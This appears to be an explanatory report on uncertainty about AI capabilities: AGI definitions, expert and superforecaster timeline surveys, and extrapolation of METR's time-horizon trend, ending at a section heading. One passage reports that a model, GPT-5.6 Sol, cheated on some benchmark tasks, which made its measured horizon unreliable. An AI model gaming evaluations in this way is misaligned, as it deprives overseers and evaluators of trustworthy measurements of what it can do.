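# Uncertainty about the limits of AI capabilities, and what it does to forecasting, risk assessment and regulation

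## What is uncertain about AI capabilities

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that would otherwise require human thought, such as writing software, translating a contract or proving a theorem. Most current debate concerns general-purpose models, which developers train on very large collections of text, images and other data, and which people then use for many different tasks. A model's capability is what it can do when someone prompts, equips and runs it well, whether or not anyone has yet seen it do so. This capability emerges from training rather than from code written line by line, so developers find out what a model can do mostly by testing it.

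People do not always discover everything a model can do, or discover it in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, found that new abilities sometimes appear unpredictably and that tests before release do not reliably show how useful or risky a model will be in practice. This matters because many abilities have harmful uses as well as good ones. For example, a model that writes working code can also help someone write malware. Lawmakers may act too late if they wait for firm evidence, but acting early may lock in poor rules.

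### What AI could do in late 2026

By November 2026 the best models could contribute to first-rate mathematical research and finish tasks that take a skilled person about a week, though they remained weaker at work that calls for judgment. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that he found it by working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct. Ability in software and related work is usually measured by the time horizon, which is the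 length of task, in skilled people's working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, updated its measurements the same week in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) put the leading models' time horizon at about one working week. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

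Descriptions of what AI can do become outdated quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed multi-day projects and mathematics problems that need novel insight among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. Neither would belong on such a list in November 2026.

### Three questions about limits

Arguments about the limits of AI often confuse three questions that need different evidence: what an existing model can do at its best, how far current methods can go, and when AI will reach a given level. Researchers can study the first by running experiments on the model. They can't test every model that current methods might still produce, so opinions about how far those methods can go rest on past trends, theory, and estimates of how much computing power, data and energy developers will be able to get. Predicting when AI will reach a given level requires all of this and a judgement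 about how fast AI will improve.

The Riemann proof illustrates the difference. Once several independent programs had checked the Lean code, a reader could be about as sure as mathematics allows that Claude could help an expert reach a proof of that difficulty. That reader could still have no firm view on whether current methods will ever produce a model that chooses good research directions. Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model during training for good results, has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America noted that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Even someone convinced that current methods will eventually produce a model with good research judgment might not know whether to expect it in two years or twenty.

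It is hard to establish what even existing models can do at their best, partly because there is no obvious point at which to stop trying for a better result. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) contrasted the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt, with Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Some models also give better answers when they have more computing time, so their effective ability can rise after training. A short trial therefore may not show the most a model can do.

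Measurements of existing models are also uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is about 12 times the lower bound, or about 3.6 doublings. Time horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months over the preceding years, so the interval for this one model spanned about two years of progress.

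Estimates diverge further when they come from different kinds of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. This suggests that benchmark horizons do not reliably describe everyday company work, but it does not settle what the models can do at their best, because results in that work also depend on how staff set the tasks and how much context they supply.

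Better access to the companies would remove some of this doubt, though probably not all. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations who had seen it remained significantly unsure what to conclude from it.

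### What AGI means

Asking when AI will reach a level of capability requires specifying the level, and people most often choose artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term loosely means AI that matches or beats skilled people at most or all cognitive work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts, and these concepts require quite different levels of capability.

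Some definitions of AGI concern paid work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify whether "most" is counted in tasks, hours or wages. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", which offers nothing to measure.

Surveys of researchers tend to ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) says HLMI is achieved when unaided machines "can accomplish every task better and more cheaply ...". This is a strict standard, because machines fail it if people remain better or cheaper at even one task. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same label for machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical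 person, with no requirement that they be cheaper.

Another definition leaves out physical work and sets a higher standard. Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), a term from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, has to match or exceed the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a lower standard in 2025, comparing AI with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition such as memory and reasoning. On their scale, the earlier OpenAI models GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored 27% and 57%, with long-term memory among the weak areas.

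Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so examining a model alone could not show that it qualifies. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often interpret this as economic growth becoming ten times faster.

People could agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because they define AGI differently. Suppose a company builds a system that does every kind of remote desk work as well as the best professionals, but cannot fit a boiler or lift a patient. It is TED-AI, but it is not HLMI as Grace and colleagues define it, since there are tasks it cannot do. Whether it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter depends on how one measures the value of manual work, and whether it is transformative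 depends on how the economy changes afterwards.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasts also differ in the stage they refer to. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; it is deployed in widely used products and workflows; and it begins to transform society, with measurable effects on productivity, jobs or national security. In July 2025, for example, an experimental OpenAI model that had not been released to the public solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level.

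The gaps between stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. According to Bengio and colleagues, medical AI systems that in research settings diagnose as well as people often need another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and physician training. But software can also spread fast. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. So the history of electricity gives reason to expect some delay but is a poor basis for estimating its length.

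A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs before 2045 may therefore both be right. Survey designers know about this problem, and the wording reproduced in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) includes the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". The two still get mixed up. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the question on full automation of labor asked when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the job better and more cheaply. Read literally, that question is about capability, but Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as also requiring economic deployment. Some respondents may have read the question the same way, which could help explain why researchers in 2023 placed full automation 69 years later than HLMI.

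Which stage matters depends on the decision. A ministry planning retraining schemes can watch the labour market and adjust. Someone worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons has to look at capability, because a dangerous ability can do damage long before it is widely used.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Different kinds of uncertainty call for different methods. The simplest kind is what economists call risk, where the possible outcomes and their probabilities are both known. For example, each face of a fair die has a probability of one in six, so a game paying the number shown in dollars is worth (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) / 6 = $3.50 a roll on average.

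A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain relies on measurements and physical models, both of which contain errors. But after a thousand such forecasts, anyone can check whether it rained on about 700 of those days. Forecasters can use that record to correct their models, and the public can use it to judge whom to trust. This is ordinary uncertainty, and parts of AI forecasting resemble it. In January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40. She had a defined quantity, several years of data and a date on which to check the result. A checkable forecast like this can be corrected, and by early March she already thought hers was much too low.

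AGI is a case of deep uncertainty, in which the people involved do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The uncertainty is deep because AGI forecasters, unlike meteorologists, have no series of past cases they can use to settle their disagreements. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In one 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81% likelihood that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%. OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, and a solution to the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

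New evidence can also change the model that forecasters use, whereas no roll of a fair die changes the odds for the next one. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts within days in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would exist before 2029. All of them now expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down.

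Disagreements can also come from values. A government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh security against innovation differently, and more measurement won't resolve that difference.

Even under deep uncertainty, experts can describe plausible outcomes. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, worked with Bengio and colleagues to describe four broad paths for AI to 2030: progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. They judged all four plausible and found little expert consensus on which was most likely. They compared a stall to the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. In that scenario, AI in 2030 handles tasks that would take a person hours. The leading models had already exceeded that level on METR's tasks by November 2026, so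 a stall now would start from a higher level than the scenario assumed. We cannot tell from these measurements whether progress over the next four years will slow, continue at the same pace or accelerate.

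## What forecasters say about AGI, and how the question changes the answer

Published forecasts of AGI differ by decades. Some people who follow AI closely expect it within two or three years, while a large panel of experts gives dates around the middle of the century. Much of the gap exists because forecasters answer different questions, so a date means little unless the reader knows exactly which event it refers to and the month of the forecast.

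### The main forecasts

The most detailed recent figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes superforecasters, people who predicted accurately in earlier forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of the round that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

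Two other projects pool the views of many people. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys researchers who have published in leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them answered in October 2023. Metaculus, a website, combines its users' predictions, and its AGI question has drawn nearly 2,000 responses. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by 80,000 Hours, gives the results of that question as of February 2026.

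The AI Futures Project, the small team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its dates mainly on trends in AI performance. Its members revised them in November 2026, after METR's report on Anthropic.

Leaders of AI companies typically say that AGI is two to five years away, according to 80,000 Hours. In October 2026 Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, said it was two to three years away. In April he had called AGI very likely within five years, and in June he had said three to five years, give or take a year, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), by the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻.

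| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Central estimate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that a commercial AI system outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same as above | 2047, if it happens before 2100 (80% likely) | Forecasting Research Institute |
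| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) | 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts | October 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Metaculus users | February 2026 | AI passes a four-part test that includes robotics | 2033 | 80,000 Hours |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI | 2027 | Lifland and colleagues |
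| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | AI has all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | Late 2028 to late 2029 | 澎湃新闻 |

Metaculus requires some physical work, which LEAP leaves out. LEAP's system has to be on sale, but an automated research staff could exist inside one company without the public knowing, and could be useless at law or accounting.

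80,000 Hours argues that the Metaculus test is too strict for anyone interested in office work or science, because it requires robotics, which lags behind. It also finds the test too lenient, because a system could pass without being able to carry out long projects or reach new scientific insights, and so still be unable to do most remote jobs. The first fault makes the forecast date later and the second makes it earlier, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

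Company forecasts tend to be even vaguer. 澎湃新闻 reports that Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, says the same forecast is about human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. A system could meet the second description years before it met the first.

### What LEAP's date of 2050 means

LEAP's headline date is easy to misread. The institute asked panellists how likely it is that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, supposing that it does. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. The date therefore leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not reach agreement this century. To find the overall chance of AGI by a given year, one has to multiply:

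P(AGI by year *t*) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by year *t*, given AGI before 2100)

Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, experts gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 0.8, their estimate of the chance that it arrives before 2100, gives overall chances of about 20%, 40% and 60%.

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% (2050) and 75% (2065), so linear interpolation puts the date in 2057 or 2058. This is approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately, and the expert with the median probability may not be the one with the median date. The adjustment widens the gap between LEAP's experts and Metaculus from 17 years to about 24. The superforecasters' date needs the same adjustment, because their answers imply a 40% chance by 2047.

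The institute's post defines AGI in two ways, so it is less clear what the panel has to agree on. In the main text, AGI is a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote instead describes a commercial system that "outperforms the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The footnote requires better performance, but it has no cost limit and doesn't require success in every occupation, so it isn't obvious which version AI would satisfy sooner. The 2050 date is better read as applying to the main text's definition, because that definition is precise enough for a panel to judge and the footnote looks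 like a loose summary of it.

Relying on agreement may also make the date later, because panellists who accept the same definition could still argue for years over whether a particular system meets it.

### Tasks, occupations and other wordings

The best evidence on how a question's wording affects forecasts comes from the AI Impacts survey, because its respondents came from one population and answered in the same month. They forecast that machines would beat people at every task in 2047 and that labor would be fully automated in 2116. This 69-year gap is more than twice the gap of about 30 years between the forecasts of the AI Futures Project and LEAP's experts.

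80,000 Hours finds the difference hard to justify, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every job. People might still want humans in certain roles, such as the priesthood, but that would justify the difference only if respondents were thinking about adoption rather than feasibility.

Another pair of answers is harder to defend. The researchers gave machines a 25% chance of being able to do every task by about 2032, but gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. A machine that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks, so the narrower achievement cannot be less likely than the broader one. Respondents seem to have reacted to whatever each question brought to mind rather than applying a general view of AI.

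Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can shift the estimated date of AGI by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts, for example, asks some people for the year in which the probability reaches 50%, and others for the probability by a particular year. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers to both.

One response is to pool the answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* gives the tasks and occupations questions equal weight, and reports that the median expert puts the automation of all tasks or occupations at 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. Pooling stops anyone from quoting only the wording that suits their argument. But the pooled figure doesn't correspond to any event respondents were asked about, so it is more useful as a measure of researchers' uncertainty than as a forecast.

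### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP had its own problem with wording. In the first round, in summer 2025, the institute described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and compresses years of research into days or weeks. *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which announced the results, at first reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

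*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), an EA Forum post, objected that even the survey's slow scenario contained a great deal of progress. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. Panellists had no option for anything slower. The critic worried that calling this much progress "slow" would lead panellists to treat it as a minimum.

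One of LEAP's authors replied that panellists were choosing the best match, so anyone who expected stagnation could still pick the slow scenario. Some panellists thought that scenario had already arrived. This explains how a pessimist could answer, but it does not rule out an effect from the label. To measure that effect, the institute would have to give a different set of scenarios to a comparable group. By November 2026 the leading models could complete tasks that take people about a week, which has weakened the complaint about software but not about household robots.

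The critic also objected to the arithmetic. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. Someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of it.

A panellist's prediction of how the panel will vote can be close to the probability they assign to the outcome, depending on how they expect others to vote. Suppose a panellist thinks that 90% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario if progress is rapid, and that 5% will choose it otherwise. If *p* is the probability of rapid progress, the expected share is 0.9*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*). An answer of 23% then implies that *p* is about 21%, so treating the answer as a probability introduces little error. But if the panellist expects those shares to be 40% and 15%, the same answer implies a probability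 of 32%. And a panellist who reports the most likely share instead of the average would answer 5% in the original example, despite putting the chance of rapid progress at 21%.

The LEAP author defended the method, saying that the institute could score and reward predictions of other people's answers. But the institute accepted that its presentation needed to change, and by early December 2025 it had reworded the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the state of AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The blogger titotal, who had pressed for the change, explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

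The AGI question from spring 2026 also depends on what panellists will say, but it avoids this flaw because the institute asked directly for the probability that a majority would agree.

### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within each person

A list of central dates shows how much forecasters disagree with one another. It doesn't show how unsure each of them is. Statisticians separate the two by splitting the variance, a measure of spread equal to the square of the standard deviation:

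total variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their mean dates

Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2035 with a standard deviation of 10 years, and another expects it in 2055 with a standard deviation of 20. Their variances are 100 and 400, which average 250. Each mean date is 10 years from the midpoint, 2045, which adds another 100. The variance of their combined forecast is therefore 350, and disagreement accounts for only 29% of it. If they agreed on a mean date but stayed as unsure as before, the standard deviation of the combined forecast would fall from about 19 years to about 16.

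Experts disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, and individual forecasts can also span a wide range. In the pooled AI Impacts data, the middle half of experts gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation of tasks or occupations by 2048. LEAP's figures show the range within individual forecasts. Even assuming AGI arrives this century, the experts' 25% and 75% dates are 26 years apart.

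A forecast's central date reveals little when the range around it is wide. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast when artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would arrive. Kokotajlo's range, from his 10th to his 90th percentile, ran from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's ran from 2028 to 2165. People often cite both men as believers in short timelines, yet each gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would take more than 130 years to arrive.

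Someone with such a wide range can change their central estimate substantially without being inconsistent. Lifland's median for TED-AI was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 that July and 2035 by November. Later evidence suggested earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought forward their dates for the automated coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November 2026 the team's members gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

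LEAP's panel changed its views more slowly. In summer 2025, the institute asked the panel where AI's impact by 2040 would fall on a ten-point scale of technologies, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. When the institute asked again nine months later, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of those who answered both times gave a second rating within one point of their first.

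### What remains when the definitions match

Several groups have answered the Metaculus question or one with the same definition, which makes their dates easier to compare. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a group of especially successful forecasters who had studied AI more closely, gave about 28% by 2030. That is a similar chance about 18 years earlier. 80,000 Hours points out that ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts and led many people to expect AGI sooner, so some of the gap reflects new evidence. Some of it may also reflect who takes part, because people who choose to study AI closely may already have expected a lot from it.

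Timing also complicates the comparison between LEAP and the AI Futures Project. LEAP's experts answered six months before METR's report on Anthropic, which was the largest reason for the AI Futures Project's new dates. The median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The same experts might well give earlier dates now, though their small shift over the previous nine months suggests that they would not move their dates as far as 2027.

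Forecasts are easier to compare when they are about the same event and made in the same month. Two such forecasts disagree, but only slightly. Lifland and colleagues think AI will probably be able to replace a company's human researchers at some point in 2027. Writing eight days after them, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance somewhat below 50%, but said that unless someone slowed development down, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

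The gap is wider for broader abilities. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a testable definition of the "powerful AI" that Anthropic predicted would arrive by early 2027, and puts the chance of it arriving by then at about 6%. Without a shared definition, this disagreement could have stayed hidden.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks TED-AI, as the AI Futures Project defines it, is unlikely by the end of 2027, even though he largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier post. He argues that the project treats the step from automating AI research to mastering all other cognitive work as one more research milestone, whereas people with longer timelines expect that step to depend on data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. METR studied only how much AI was speeding up AI development, so its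 report cannot show which side is right.

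## How trends in AI performance are turned into dates

Forecasters who expect AGI within a few years mostly get their dates by extrapolation. They pick a measure that rises as AI improves, estimate how fast it is rising, decide what level would count as a milestone, and calculate when the trend will reach that level. Reasonable people can make different choices at each step, and these differences can move the date by years.

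### How METR measures a time horizon

Forecasters most often use the trend in METR's time horizon, which METR measures by first timing people on tasks. From January to November 2026, METR used a set of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score automatically. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, in which METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. These people have never seen the project, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for someone who knows the code. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of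 the tasks and relied on an expert's figure instead.

Each AI model then attempts every task six times, with software that lets it run commands and use other tools. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR describes the decline by fitting a logistic curve for each model:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *t* is the time people need for a task and *p* is the probability that the model completes it. The fit gives α, which is higher for more capable models, and β, which measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

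The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 0.5. The left side is then ln 1 = 0, so *t* = 2^(α/β). For the 80% horizon the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so *t* = 2^((α − 1.39)/β). Suppose a model has α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with *t* in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 26 minutes.

Both horizons come from the same curve, so they are not separate measurements. A model that improves only on very long tasks can end up with a flatter curve, and therefore a shorter 80% horizon, without getting worse at short tasks.

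A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and AI is usually several times faster on tasks it completes. A model's chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

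METR's formula also assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line with a flexible curve, which better predicted success on data they had held back. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises almost steadily elsewhere. A tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models moved through the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4's release in 2023 and early 2025, so the trend in those years probably overstates how much they improved. The small rise in difficulty over that range can't explain the rapid growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of about 320. That is one doubling every 3.7 months, in a range where difficulty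 rises more steeply with task length.

### The measured trend

The horizon's estimated growth rate depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the 228 tasks in January 2026, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days from 2023 onward, and 89 days from 2024 onward.

METR published new measurements in November 2026, using tasks that take people far longer. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January figures, had already reported growth of about ten times a year, up from about three times before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable part of spending on compute. The November figures don't show a slowdown yet.

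The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's previous set of 170 tasks, compared with 131 days on the new set. The new tasks lowered the estimates for older models (by 57% for one version of GPT-4) and raised those for newer ones (by 55% for GPT-5), which made the trend steeper.

Errors in timing people seem to have little effect on the doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertain human times and to include people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves changed more. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a large systematic error in human times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

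This reanalysis could not test for one possible error. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the doubling time could be wrong too. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it thought would take eight hours or more. Errors of this kind hardly affect the estimate of growth since 2019, because that growth spans such a wide range of task lengths. The recent acceleration is less certain because it depends more on the long tasks.

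### From a trend to a date

With a steady doubling time, the calculation is short:

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

In May 2026 METR's longest measured 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. Suppose the target is 167 hours, which is one month of full-time work. The horizon would have to double about 5.75 times to reach it (167 / 3.1 = 53.9). That would take 23 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and 40 months if it doubles every seven. The table gives the wait from May 2026 for this target and two longer ones.

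| Doubling time | 167 hours (one work month) | 2,000 hours (one work year) | 6,000 hours (three work years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 17 months (October 2027) | 28 months (September 2028) | 33 months (February 2029) |
| 4 months | 23 months (April 2028) | 37 months (June 2029) | 44 months (January 2030) |
| 7 months | 40 months (September 2029) | 65 months (October 2031) | 76 months (September 2032) |

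The forecast date depends most on the doubling time and the target task length. If the doubling time is seven months instead of four, AI reaches one-work-month tasks 17 months later and three-work-year tasks 33 months later, because every doubling takes three months longer. Raising the target from one work month to three work years adds 21 months with a four-month doubling time and 36 months with a seven-month one.

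An error in the current horizon usually matters less, because it adds the same delay however far away the target is. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered is 1.2 doublings, or five months at the faster rate and eight at the slower.

Sometimes the starting point is far more uncertain than that. In June 2026 METR could not settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. If the horizon doubles every four months, the gap between those values represents 18 months of progress. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

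The gap is larger still if the starting point comes from everyday work instead of benchmarks. Naam estimates that the benchmark-based 80% horizon of the best models was 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026, which he says is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for work inside the company. That puts OpenAI's estimate at about 12 minutes. Starting from 12 minutes adds seven doublings, or 28 months at the faster rate. The delay may be longer, because Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend.

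Forecasters have to choose a doubling time before they know whether a recent change will last. In January, when Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, the longest was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she went higher because growth might have sped up. A four-month doubling time would have given around 40 hours, roughly the level the best models had reached by November.

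The newer figures bring the dates forward. A researcher who helped create the measure wrote in a note for METR that the original trend put a 50% horizon of one work month in 2030. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach that length after two doublings. These would take about seven months at the recent rate and 14 at the old one, which puts the date between mid-2027 and early 2028. A horizon of that length at 80% reliability would take longer.

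Even 80% may be too low a standard, because the same researcher points out that some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. In the example above, the 50% horizon is 128 minutes, but the 98% horizon is less than two minutes. That figure is only illustrative, because METR would need around 300 varied tasks at each length to measure a 99% horizon.

### Growth faster than exponential

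All of these dates assume that the doubling time stays the same. If each doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before, and the first takes *D* months, then *n* doublings take:

*D* × (1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*) months

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before (*r* = 0.9), AI reaches the three-work-year target in 27 months, compared with 44 at a constant pace. If each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before, it takes 73 months. A small change in pace, compounded over eleven doublings, therefore shifts the date more than most measurement errors do.

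When *r* is below 1, an unlimited number of doublings takes a finite time. In the example, that time is 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, after which the formula gives an infinite time horizon. The choice of target therefore matters less, because even a target of a million hours would be reached within those 40 months.

One argument for expecting an infinite horizon is that AGI should be able to finish any task that people can, however long. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point. The METR researcher thinks this is a good argument, but it doesn't establish when the change would begin or how sharp it would be. Milestones short of AGI may also need only a finite horizon.

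An exponential fits the data well so far, but this is only weak evidence about the next ten doublings. For models released from 2019 to March 2025, METR found that steady exponential growth fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date. The faster growth since 2024 could be the start of hyperbolic growth or a one-time change to a faster steady rate. METR has not fitted a curve that levels off, because its data show no slowdown and small differences in the data would produce very different ceilings.

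### Compute-based models and the AI Futures model

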